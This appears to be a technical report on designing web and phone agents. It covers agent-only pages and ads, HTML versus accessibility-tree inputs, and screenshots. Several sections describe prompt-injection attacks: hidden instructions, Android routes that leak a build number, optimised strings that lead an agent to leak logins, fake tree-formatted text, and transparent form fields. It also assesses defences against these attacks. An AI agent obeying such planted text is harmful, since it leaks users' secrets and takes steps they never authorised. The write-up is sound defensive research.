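In mid-2026, *Time* magazine began sending AI agents their own version of its pages, with advertisements that human readers do not get. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested the same article several times, changing only the User-Agent header. He received 303 kilobytes of HTML when the header identified Chrome or Google's search crawler, and 13 kilobytes of plain text when it identified Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The agents' copy of a list page also contained questions and answers promoting Ally Bank, labeled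 "sponsored content". MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, replicated the findings.

*Time* sells these advertisements openly. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the advertising company Mobian converts the pages and generates each advertisement from a client's brief. A designer's list of writers should therefore include intermediaries such as Mobian. Mobian's chief executive told Digiday that influencing an agent may matter more than influencing a person, because an agent can repeat the message to many users. Mobian measures how the advertisements affect AI answers, but the article gives no results.

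Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found an advertisement on about a quarter of the pages he requested. Each advertisement came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the agent's copy of the page. The label is at the top, so a system that splits the page into pieces could pass on the advertiser's text without the label. Even if every statement in that text were true, it could mislead the agent, which would take it for the magazine's own reporting.

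Lane's test also shows that an audit can easily go wrong. Both he and Schmalbach found that the site refused requests under the name ChatGPT-User. When Lane repeated his requests with different software, he received the page with its advertisements. According to Lane, the site had compared the declared name with the connection's fingerprint and rejected the mismatch.

Chen and colleagues measured how common such pages are by loading 4,705 popular sites with the same browser under different names. They fetched each page three times as Chrome to measure how much it changed on its own. When the browser identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 74% of sites sent the same page, 21% refused the request and 5% sent a different page. When it identified itself as an invented bot with no link to AI, 2.9% of sites sent a different page, so much of that 5% has little to do with AI.

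After reviewing the differences by hand, Chen and colleagues found only four sites that served text to AI systems but not to browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, one served an introductory note, and the fourth, a news publisher, served a bank's sponsored text, which matches the reports about *Time*. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could not send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses and may have missed sites that reserve special pages for verified agents.

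Refusals mattered more often. When a model answered from a refusal notice, its answer nearly always differed materially from one based on the real page. Most refusals seem to have targeted requests that gave a fetcher's name without proving they came from it. When the researchers used Anthropic's own fetcher through its product, it received 77% of the pages that sites had withheld from their imitation of it.

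Sites more often address AI systems in public. About 17% of the domains in the study publish an `llms.txt` file, which contains information for language models, and about 70 sites use it to tell models how to describe the site or which products to recommend. Including such a directive raised the share of answers that followed it by 6.9 percentage points. Telling the model to treat retrieved text as untrusted only reduced this increase to 6.7 points.

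A site can also show agents malicious content. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a test page of software documentation that showed only agents a request for a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor disclosed the key with each of the three models he tried. This was a small demonstration on an internal site, and none of the four sites in the larger study did anything similar.

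Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would expose sites that identify agents by the name they declare, but it could miss sites that identify them by their connection or behaviour, because the second visit might also look like an agent's.

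## Choosing between page source and the accessibility tree

An agent that reads web pages as text can receive either the page source or the accessibility tree. The tree is usually much shorter. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent for a year, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)". The field's HTML takes more than 100 lines, most of them nested containers and styling hooks, while the tree describes it in two. Tests published in 2026 show that whether the shorter input is better depends on the model and the task, though designers of web agents have mostly assumed that it is.

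### How a harness produces the tree

BrowserGym requests the tree through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets other programs inspect and control the browser. BrowserGym then discards nodes with no accessible content and indents the rest to show which node contains which. *Region4Web* does the same with a few changes. For example, when an image or link has no name, it adds the image's file address or the link's target from the DOM.

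Desktop agents get the accessibility tree from the operating system. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate real computers, reads it through separate accessibility tools on Ubuntu and Windows and converts it to XML. A desktop tree covers everything on the screen, so the web page may be a small part of it. In one capture from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), only 448 of the 2,730 nodes came from the web page, a forum. The rest belonged to the desktop and to the browser's menus and buttons.

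Most harnesses then filter the tree. The harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) drops nodes that are off screen, hidden by `display:none`, covered by another element, or missing an identifier that an action could refer to. Above the tree, it adds the goal, the last action, any error message and the page's address.

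On the checkout page, these rules would remove the off-screen sentence about sales tax. The agent would lose a fact it may need, along with any command that someone had planted there. The rules would also remove the Buy button whenever the banner covers it, so the filtered tree would show a difference between the covered and uncovered states that the unfiltered tree does not. The agent would still have to work out why the button is missing, and might wrongly conclude that the mug is out of stock. In a harness that numbers only buttons, links and fields, the rule about identifiers would remove the price as well.

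Other harnesses filter differently. Pan and colleagues, for instance, select elements by tag, visibility, usability and content. Two agents that both read "the accessibility tree" can therefore receive quite different text.

### HTML helped some models and hurt others

*Read More, Think More*, a paper from NEC, compared HTML with the accessibility tree on WorkArena L1, a benchmark of 330 office tasks on the workplace platform ServiceNow. The tasks, such as ordering items and filling in records, comprise 33 types with ten versions each. The agents had up to 15 steps per task and selected elements by identifier. GPT-5.1 received about 6,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per step with the tree and about 57,000 with HTML.

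| Model and thinking setting | Success with tree | Success with HTML | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
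| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

With 330 tasks, sampling error could account for changes of up to about 7 points, so the smaller ones may be chance.

The paper attributes the pattern to model capability, using proprietary models as a proxy for more capable ones, but a narrower ability seems to matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a large budget and the two gpt-oss models at high effort all scored between 45% and 47% with the tree. With HTML, Gemini gained 11 points, while the gpt-oss models lost 8 and 19. The difference is probably in how well they handle long inputs, which is also how the paper explains the loss by o3-mini, an older proprietary model. So a designer can't tell from a model's success with the tree whether it will benefit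 from HTML.

With more thinking, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained roughly twice as much from using HTML instead of the accessibility tree. gpt-oss-20b did worse with HTML, and more thinking widened the gap because going from low to high effort raised its success by 26 points with the tree but by only 9 with HTML.

Some of the difference comes from formatting. In the main comparison, the accessibility tree used indentation and the HTML used tags. When the researchers also wrote the tree with XML tags, GPT-5.1 at high effort scored 60.0% with it, and the gain from HTML fell to 13.3 points. With both inputs indented, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.7 points from HTML. The gpt-oss models did worse with HTML in both formats.

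### Layout data and grounding errors

The researchers had added layout information to the HTML, including z-index, a number that helps determine which of two overlapping elements is on top. The results therefore don't show that source code alone improves success.

The layout data may explain part of the gain. The researchers found that with HTML, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer grounding errors overall (actions that the browser-control software rejected), while gpt-oss-20b made more. Clicks that another element intercepted became less common for all three. On the checkout page, the z-index and element positions together could show an agent that the banner lies over the Buy button.

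However, gpt-oss-20b referred much more often to elements that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake more often with a small thinking budget, but not with a large one. GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed.

The researchers did not test HTML without the layout data, so the layout data's contribution is still a hypothesis. They also did not test an accessibility tree with layout data added, which might provide some of the benefit with far fewer tokens than HTML. Yin and colleagues do something similar when they label dialogs that block the page.

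### Which tasks gained from HTML

*Read More, Think More* gives each task type's contribution to the overall score. When these contributions are converted into success rates within each type, GPT-5.1 at high effort gained about 48 points on filtering lists, 37 on sorting them and 25 on reading charts. It lost about 12 points on forms and barely changed on ordering from a catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about 65 points on filtering, which accounts for most of its improvement. gpt-oss-20b at high effort lost mainly on catalogue orders (41 points) and forms (36 points). Success at navigating menus did not change for any model. The paper's breakdown for two of the Qwen models contradicts their overall results and is best ignored.

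An agent that mostly fills in forms would probably gain little from HTML, even with a strong model.

### Adding earlier observations

The researchers also added observations from earlier steps to the current accessibility tree. Including nine earlier trees in full brought the input to about 39,000 tokens per step, while including only the changes at each step brought it to about 13,700. GPT-5.1 at high effort rose from 55.8% to 58.8% with either version. Gemini 2.5 Flash on a small budget benefited more, rising from 28.5% to 39.4% with the full trees and to 33.3% with the changes. Across nine model settings, only one result was lower than without history, by 0.3 points.

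A record of changes is short because most actions change little. *Region4Web* examined recorded sessions on 137 websites and found that 53% of actions that stayed on the same page neither added nor removed elements.

Agents with a history were also less likely to repeat their previous action, especially when they had little time to think, but in the imitation-learning experiments, seeing the previous action made policies more likely to repeat it. The language-model agents may have avoided this problem because they had not learned from recordings of the same task.

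### Methods that shorten the page

The NEC researchers then studied what happens when a harness removes part of the HTML. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods in 32 configurations, with the full page and random selection as baselines. The tests used 33 WorkArena tasks and 300 single steps from WebLinx, a benchmark of recorded sessions on real websites.

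To find out which information an agent needs from a page, the researchers removed pieces of information, such as one element's text or one attribute, from successful runs and checked whether the agent then failed. The smallest removal they found that caused failure averaged 1.9 pieces on WorkArena and 1.5 on WebLinx. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of cases in which it kept all the necessary pieces. Coverage correlated strongly with task success. Computing it for WorkArena took 48 minutes, while running the agents took 232 hours.

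The benchmarks required different information. Removing all text reduced coverage by 59.5 points on WebLinx but by 30.5 on WorkArena. On WorkArena, removing the `id` attribute reduced coverage by 16.9 points, and removing `class` reduced it by 10.2. BrowserGym's accessibility tree omits both attributes, which could be another reason why HTML helped on WorkArena. If so, HTML may help less on sites where most of the useful information is in the text.

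Shortening the HTML takes time too. An agent using Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, took 65.7 seconds per WorkArena step with the full HTML. FocusAgent, which uses a language model to choose the relevant elements, took 105.7 seconds just to shorten one page. Keeping only the elements that appear in the accessibility tree took 0.3 seconds. Methods that search for elements related to the task took up to about 3 seconds, but they could miss a control whose text shared no words with the user's goal.

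The best compromise was a pruning program that a language model refined on separate examples from the same benchmark. It cut the HTML to about a fifth of its length and the time per step to 30.2 seconds, while keeping 84% of the original success rate. On WebLinx, a program made the same way was 3.1 times faster than using the full page and kept 89%. Because this method needs examples from the same benchmark, it is better suited to an agent for one company's software than to one that visits arbitrary sites.

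The pruning program still lost about one in six successes. This result also complicates the division between proprietary and open models in *Read More, Think More*, because Qwen3.5-122B is open and did better with the full page than with a fifth of it. But the test was small and did not include an ordinary accessibility tree.

*Region4Web* shortens the tree instead. A small model divides it into regions that each serve one purpose, such as a search form or a product card, and a second model describes each region. The agent's own model then picks the regions relevant to the task and receives a digest containing those regions in full and a short statement of purpose for each of the others. The harness updates the digest when the page changes, for as long as the agent stays on it. The agent can request the whole page if the digest leaves out something it needs, and it did so in 38% of tasks.

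On WebArena's 812 tasks, the digest reduced the average observation across four models from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens per step and raised success by 2.3 points. Each model's gain, between 1.7 and 3.0 points, could be due to chance on its own, but all four improved. Results varied more by site, with Qwen3.5-27B rising from 22.9% to 38.6% on shopping and falling from 53.8% to 46.2% on content management.

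Grouping seems to matter as well as length. On a subset of 165 tasks, GPT-5.1 completed 48.5% with the ordinary tree and 53.9% with the digest. When the harness selected individual elements instead of regions, success fell to 46.1%, although the observation was about as short as the digest.

This result is compatible with the gain from HTML because *Region4Web* reorganises information already in the tree, whereas the HTML in *Read More, Think More* added information the tree lacked. Neither paper compares the digest with HTML.

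A harness can also avoid ever sending the model a full page. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) describes OdoBot, which follows paths through a prepared model of a site and uses the language model only to choose among a few elements. It completed 76.4% of runs on 45 tasks. Agent-E, a competing agent, had a 9% higher success rate but used 77% more tokens per task, or about 1.6 times as many per completed task.

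### Pages with an incomplete tree

Some applications draw their content as a picture on an HTML canvas. According to Vardanyan, Google Sheets, Figma and Canva work largely this way, so their cells and shapes do not appear as separate elements in either the DOM or the accessibility tree. Switching from the tree to page source won't help, so the agent needs a screenshot or another interface.

A more common problem is a control without a name. Suppose the shop had written its Buy button like this:

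```html
<button class="buy-now"><img src="cart.svg"></button>
```

The tree would contain a button with no name. The source still has two clues to the button's purpose, the class and the file name, although a developer could have chosen any names for them.

WebAIM, an organisation that promotes web accessibility, scans the home pages of the top million websites every year. In 2026, 95.9% had at least one detectable accessibility failure, up from 94.8% in 2025 and the first rise since 2020 (McSaveney, 2026, *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*). The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 in 2025 (WebAIM, *tolerating inaccessibility*).

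These totals overstate the problem for agents. WebAIM (2025) found that the most common failure was text with too little contrast, on 79.1% of pages, and contrast has no effect on the tree. Missing names are more relevant. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) gives these figures from the two latest scans:

| Failure | Home pages in 2025 | Home pages in 2026 |
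|---|---|---|
| Image without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
| Link without text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button without text | 29.6% | 30.6% |

Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors per home page in WebAIM's 2025 scan, the most of any category. In *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) found at least one critical failure on 64% of 59,400 product pages. These audits show how often an accessibility tree lacks information, but not how many agent tasks fail as a result. They look for barriers to people, and an agent can often guess the purpose of an unnamed field from the text beside it.

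AI-written websites have similar gaps. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) found unlabelled fields and unnamed buttons in sites built by coding agents. Some agents that were given accessibility guidance wrote more descriptive labels, but these no longer contained the words on screen. A browsing agent told to press "Buy" might then find only "Complete your order" in the accessibility tree.

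Benchmarks may hide these problems. *Region4Web* notes that WebArena's sites have consistently good accessibility trees, so success rates there probably overstate how well an agent that reads only the tree would do on ordinary websites.

### A rule for choosing

The accessibility tree, written with tags and accompanied by a record of recent changes, is a sensible default. Before switching to HTML, the designer should run the model on a sample of its real tasks with each input and count how often it refers to elements that don't exist. If it does this much more often with HTML, the designer should keep the tree, however well the model scores on other tests. The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2026, so a designer with a later model shouldn't rely on the published results.

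If the model handles the longer input, HTML with layout data is most likely to help with filtering, sorting and reading charts. A harness can still use the accessibility tree for forms and simple navigation. It can choose the input for each task and fetch the source for part of a page when the tree contains an unnamed control.

The gain from HTML has to justify its cost. Suppose a task takes ten steps and input tokens cost $1 per million. HTML adds about 50,000 tokens per step, or $0.50 per task. If it raises the success rate by 13.3 percentage points, as it did for GPT-5.1 when both inputs had tags, each additional completed task costs about $3.75, and HTML is worth using if a completed task is worth more than that. The cost may rise as pages grow. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* puts the average home page at 1,437 elements,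 22.5% more than a year earlier.

When the token budget is fixed, long observations also leave room for fewer steps. A million input tokens allow about 17 steps with HTML or 150 with the tree. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that giving an agent extra steps, by asking it to check its work and carry on, raised success on 62 WebArena tasks from 23.8% to at least 28%. Using a similar number of tokens for longer thinking or repeated sampling helped less. They did not vary observation length, so this supports the tree only indirectly.

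The $3.75 figure also excludes the greater exposure to hidden text. For an agent that can spend money or read private email, that exposure may matter more than a 13-point gain.

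## Testing for deception in text that people do not see

In the accessibility tree of the checkout page, the off-screen sentence about sales tax appears as a line labelled `StaticText`. A command planted in the same place would have the same format.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) shows an example of such a tree for a forum page. Menu links, the site's name and the title of a user's post all appear as numbered lines, each with a role and some text. The lines don't show who wrote the text or whether it appears on screen, so the model has to judge both from the wording.

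False labels can also mislead an agent, even without a planted command. According to HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a survey of millions of websites, an `aria-label` can override the name that an element would get from its visible text. A button that reads "Close" on screen could therefore be called "Buy" in the accessibility tree.

### Hidden instructions on real websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two internet-scanning services, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions and classed 87% as invisible to people. About 70% were in places that browsers do not display, such as response headers, comments and metadata. An accessibility tree omits nearly all of these, so an agent that reads page source receives more of this text than one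 that reads the tree.

The 87% is probably somewhat high because it includes text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility minimum for ordinary text, and many people can read text a little below that. Most of the instructions had modest aims, such as making scrapers produce nonsense or forbidding them to reuse content. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Some HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model, but excluding them raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so the markup probably helps models recognise a planted instruction. However, these models only wrote summaries. Agents have done much worse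 in tests where the attacker tailored the text to the agent's task.

### Nine routes into two Android agents

Phone agents have the same problem. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) points out that people using an app never act on content they can't see, but an agent can capture it. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two agent frameworks that rely mainly on Android's accessibility tree.

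MobileRun can act directly or use a manager that plans and an executor that acts. The researchers tested both modes with and without screenshots, which gave four set-ups. Mobile-Use divides the work among several specialised agents, and the researchers tested it only with screenshots added to the tree. They ran each framework on real Samsung phones with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B.

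For eight of the nine routes, the planted text was an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer. This is harmless, and using one goal makes the routes easier to compare. To test hidden text, the researchers built an app with ordinary visible content and one extra element that appeared only in the tree. For the ninth route, they added an unauthorised step to a stored guide to using an app, which MobileRun's manager reads while planning. They ran five trials of every combination, for a total of 340 on MobileRun and 80 on Mobile-Use.

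The table gives attack success rates, with MobileRun's averaged over its set-ups.

| Location of the text | Visible to the user | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element in an app | No | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | Yes | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Note | Yes | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | Yes | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
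| Calendar event | Yes | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Notification | Yes | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the same app | Yes | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from another app | Yes | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Stored planning guide | No | 100% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

On MobileRun, hidden text worked about as well as text on a web page. With Qwen, a visible note worked better than either. Hiding the text therefore helps an attacker mainly by keeping the user from noticing it, not by making the agent obey.

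The wording also varied. The note presented the build number as one more item on a shopping list, which may explain why it deceived Qwen so often. The hidden element, the notification and the two overlays used essentially the same text, and of these four, the hidden element had the highest success rate with both models on MobileRun. The user's tasks differed, though, so this doesn't show that hidden text is more persuasive.

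Mobile-Use with Qwen never completed the attacker's goal on six of the eight routes, but it took an unauthorised step in two of the five calendar trials and in one of the five trials with an overlay from another app. With the hidden element, the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in four of five trials and completed it in two of them, so a success rate alone would miss the other two.

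### What adding screenshots changed

The same experiment compared MobileRun with and without screenshots. These are average attack success rates across all the routes tested in each set-up:

| MobileRun set-up | Tree only | Tree and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, acting directly | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma, with a manager | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen, acting directly | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen, with a manager | 58% | 51% |

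The one large fall, from 89% to 62%, came from the notification, the overlays, the calendar event and the contact. Hidden text did not contribute to it, since in that set-up the hidden element succeeded in four of five trials without screenshots and in all five with them. Screenshots may make it easier to recognise a notification or an overlay as separate from the task, but the researchers did not test this.

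Completed attacks also fell partly because the agent began some and did not finish them. With screenshots, it still took an unauthorised step in every calendar and contact trial. Across all nine routes, trials with an unauthorised step fell from 41 to 33 out of 45, while completed attacks fell from 40 to 28.

It isn't surprising that screenshots gave so little protection against hidden text, because the tree was still in the input. The agent could have noticed that some text in the tree was missing from the screenshot, but nothing required it to compare the two. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) notes that attacks confined to accessibility data do not affect agents that read only screenshots. Deivasigamani and colleagues did not include such an agent, so their results don't show how much task success an agent would lose by reading only screenshots.

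### Strings optimised for one model

The Android attacks used ordinary sentences, which a filter might recognise. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) instead used a search program to find strings of text that make a particular model choose a particular action. These strings need not contain a readable command, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases could easily miss them.

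Their agent ran in BrowserGym on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and read each page through its accessibility tree. For each of five real websites, they optimised one string over 25 user goals to make the agent take an action the attacker chose, such as clicking an advertisement or closing the tab. They then tested the string on 200 goals. The attack's lowest success rate on any site was 83%. Many of the failed attacks involved user goals with one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo.

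They also simulated a malicious browser extension that adds a dialog box to login pages. They optimised a string on eight login pages and tried it on 11 others. The agent sent the attacker the username or password on six of the 11, including three where it sent both.

The strings did not work on two other models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The search also needs access to the model's internals and the exact format of the harness's commands, so the attack is most relevant to agents built from open models and published harnesses. Keeping the model and command format private makes the attack harder, but a company would be unwise to rely on that alone, because Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which strings optimised on several models at once did transfer to other models.

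### Text that imitates the tree

Planted text can also copy the format of the observation. In *DoomArena*, a toolkit for testing agents under attack, Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave agents the accessibility trees of WebArena's forum and shop. In one attack, an advertising banner carried instructions in its alternative text. In another, a pop-up displayed a bland notice about the user's account and contained hidden text written to look like part of the tree, with element numbers, roles and labels. The hidden text also included an example of the reply the agent should give.

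On the checkout page, a label inside the newsletter banner would contain text that looked like several more elements. A browser stores each element separately, so there is no doubt about where the label ends. When the harness writes the tree out as text, the model has to infer the boundaries from brackets, numbers and line breaks, all of which an attacker can type.

| Model | Banner, forum | Pop-up, forum | Banner, shop | Pop-up, shop |
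|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 94.7% | 25.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 88.5% | 40.6% | 42.7% |

The pop-up succeeded more often in every comparison, though by only 2.1 points for Claude in the shop. The imitation may partly explain this, but the attacks also differed in wording and position, and Boisvert and colleagues did not test the pop-up's message without the imitation. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the weakness in the format does not depend on the model.

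A harness could escape quotation marks and line breaks inside labels, as JSON does, so that a label could not appear to start a new element. But the model would still read the attacker's words and might follow them.

Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, made little difference on the forum. GPT-4o, used as a judge of the agent's inputs, cut attack success to zero in both environments. But it ended the task whenever it detected an attack, so the agents completed none of the users' tasks under attack.

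### An early agent that planned from the screenshot

An older experiment shows more precisely what an agent gains by not reading hidden text. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) attacked SeeAct, a two-stage web agent. It first looked at a screenshot and described its next action in words, and only then received elements from the page's HTML and chose which one to use.

The researchers added fully transparent form fields near the real ones and used labels to invite the agent to enter the user's details there. They tested 177 steps that involved personal data. With GPT-4V as the model, the agent typed the requested detail into the false field in up to 70% of steps. It then usually continued with the task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

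When the attacker wanted the user's entire request instead, the success rate was zero. Typing the whole request would have required a different plan, and the agent planned from a screenshot that looked normal. After the researchers made the planted text faintly visible, the rate rose to as much as 16%.

GPT-4V is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the reason for the difference still applies. Leaving hidden text out of the planning stage protected the plan but not the later choice of element, which used the HTML.

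### What a visible-only filter removes

The usual answer to this problem is that the harness should pass on only what the user could see. Lan and Kaul (2026) adopt this rule in *The Cognitive Firewall* and enforce it with a browser filter. They say the filter blocks a page if it finds text that is almost transparent, almost zero in size or positioned off screen, with exceptions for `aria-label` and for content further down the page.

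They tested the filter on 1,000 samples, about 240 of which used styling to hide an attack. It stopped 89 attacks. Even if all 89 were hidden this way, it caught only 37% of the hidden attacks. One likely reason is that the prototype checked only transparency and font size, while some attacks hid text behind other elements. The complete system let through less than 1% of attacks, mostly because of a model that looked for malicious intent and a program that blocked unauthorised requests.

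Many harnesses already remove some hidden elements for reasons other than security, but a more thorough filter would catch more. For example, the page cleaner in *Agentic Compilation* (2026) drops anything styled with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, to save tokens and to stop the model from trying to use inactive controls. This would remove few of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on real sites. Only 281 of them used these two rules, while 2,397 used low contrast and 1,860 were covered by another element.

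It is hard to choose a threshold for filtering out low-contrast text. A filter that removed all text below the accessibility minimum would delete genuine content from most sites, since HTTP Archive found that only 31% of mobile sites meet that minimum. A filter with a much lower threshold would let through text that most people would overlook.

Labels are a bigger problem, because agents need them. About 70% of desktop pages use `aria-label`, and it supplies the name of 28% of buttons. Many of these buttons show only an icon, such as a magnifying glass. If the filter removed every label that isn't on screen, an agent reading the tree would find buttons without names. A filter that keeps the labels, as Lan and Kaul's does, also keeps any instruction that an attacker put in one. Liao and colleagues add that many legitimate elements start out transparent and fade in, so removing transparent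 elements can break a page.

Some harnesses include link addresses in the tree, and Johnson and colleagues suggest an address as a place to hide an optimised string. The link itself can be visible, so a filter that removes invisible elements would also miss the string.

The filter also can't reliably distinguish an attack from text written for screen-reader users, because sites hide that text in the same ways, such as placing it off screen or in a box of zero size. Lan and Kaul give off-screen positioning as an example of malicious hiding. Their rule, as written, would prevent an agent from using the checkout page because of one sentence about sales tax.

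Limiting an agent to what the user can see assumes that the user is sighted. If a shop mentions only in its screen-reader text that the price includes tax, a blind customer would hear this, but the customer's agent would not have the information. The customer might also hear a command planted off screen, which a sighted person would miss. If agents began to reject pages with text for screen readers, some shops would probably delete that text to keep sales made through agents, which would leave blind customers worse off.

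Even a perfect filter for hidden text would have missed the visible note that succeeded in 90% of MobileRun trials in the Android tests. Another approach is to filter by author. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) puts placeholders such as "review" or "advertisement" in place of the parts of a page that outsiders can write. This removes outsiders' text, whether visible or hidden, and keeps the site's own labels. It depends on identifying those parts correctly, and it doesn't help if the site's owner is the attacker or if the user wants to know what the reviews say.

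### Testing a harness for hidden text

A visible-only filter is most useful for an agent that visits unfamiliar sites and can do serious damage, when losing some pages is acceptable. For other agents, keeping labels but limiting their length may be better. According to HTTP Archive, only about 1% of images have alternative text of 100 characters or more, so a 100-character limit would shorten few of these labels. It would cut off the banner text in DoomArena, which was several paragraphs long, but EIA's labels were short enough to pass. None of the experiments above tested such a limit.

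Before choosing a filter, the designer should find out which hidden text reaches the model. One way is to build a test page with a different harmless code word in each hiding place: off screen, behind another element, in tiny or transparent type, in a label, in an image description and in a link's address. If a code word appears in the complete prompt, text hidden in that place can reach the model.

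For each open route, the designer can plant an instruction with a harmless goal, like the build number in the Android tests, and run the agent on its normal tasks. The designer should also put the same instruction in visible text on a second copy of the page. If the agent obeys both, a filter that keeps only visible text will stop the hidden instruction but not the visible one. The logs should record any step towards the planted goal, since an agent that opens the settings and then gets lost has still followed the instruction.

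## Deciding whether to give the agent screenshots

An agent that gets only screenshots can't see hidden text, whether malicious or useful, but it has to find every control by its appearance. Models used to be bad at this, but the best ones have improved so much that many designers now start with screenshots and ask whether the agent needs anything else.

### How a model acts from pixels

A vision-language model divides a screenshot into small patches and turns each into numbers, which it processes together with the prompt's text. To press a button, it writes the button's position as text, and the harness clicks there. In *OS-Omni*, the format of this position depends on the device. On a desktop, the model writes short Python commands with pixel coordinates. On Android it also uses pixels, and the prompt tells it to aim for the centre of the whole control, not the icon inside it. On an iPhone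 it can give fractions of the screen, such as 0.42 of the width and 0.77 of the height. Two decimals may be enough for a phone, but on a monitor 2,560 pixels wide, a hundredth of the width is almost 26 pixels, which is wider than many icons.

Resolution affects both reading and clicking. Suppose the harness halves the width and height of a 2,560 × 1,440 screenshot to save tokens. A checkbox 16 pixels wide is then 8 pixels wide in the image, and small print may become illegible. The harness has to double the model's coordinates before it clicks, so an answer 5 pixels to the right of the checkbox's center becomes a click 10 pixels to the right on the real screen, which misses the checkbox. If the harness doesn't double the coordinates, clicks will land in the wrong place and the model will look worse than it is.

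An agent won't scroll to look for a control unless it suspects there is one to find. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes agents that failed on a copy of Wikipedia's 2001 design because the search box was at the bottom of the page. Several models, particularly those working from images, never found it and kept clicking on things that were not controls.

The agent also needs some record of earlier screens. OS-Omni's agents receive the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, keeps up to 20 screenshots. Above that limit, the harness replaces the ten oldest screenshots with a line of placeholder text but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those steps. Removing ten at a time leaves the start of the prompt unchanged for several steps, so the system can reuse its earlier processing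 of that part.

Coordinates taken from a screenshot go out of date when something on the screen moves. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that checks for this. Just before a click by coordinates, the harness compares the positions and stacking order of the windows with those in the last screenshot. If they have changed, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This check would probably miss a banner that appears inside a web page, since the browser window doesn't move.

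### What pixels add and what they lose

A screenshot shows the mug's colour and the banner over the Buy button. It also shows the content of canvas applications, which the tree omits. Wang and colleagues mention similar gaps in desktop accessibility trees, which may have no elements for custom-drawn content and may omit items in a long list until the application displays them.

In some OS-Omni tasks, the agent works on a computer and an Android phone whose screen is mirrored in a window on the desktop. The desktop's accessibility tree would probably contain the window but none of the phone's buttons. An agent that receives screenshots can operate both devices with one mouse.

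How often an agent needs visual information depends on the kind of task. For TimeWarp, a benchmark of web tasks, two annotators judged whether images, colours, icons or layout would help with each of 231 goals. They agreed on 91% of the goals, and an adjudicator settled the rest. Visual information was necessary or helpful for 59 goals, about a quarter, including 24 of the 64 shopping goals and 8 of the 47 news goals. The only goals that strictly required looking at a picture were shopping goals, such as naming the colour of a camera adapter.

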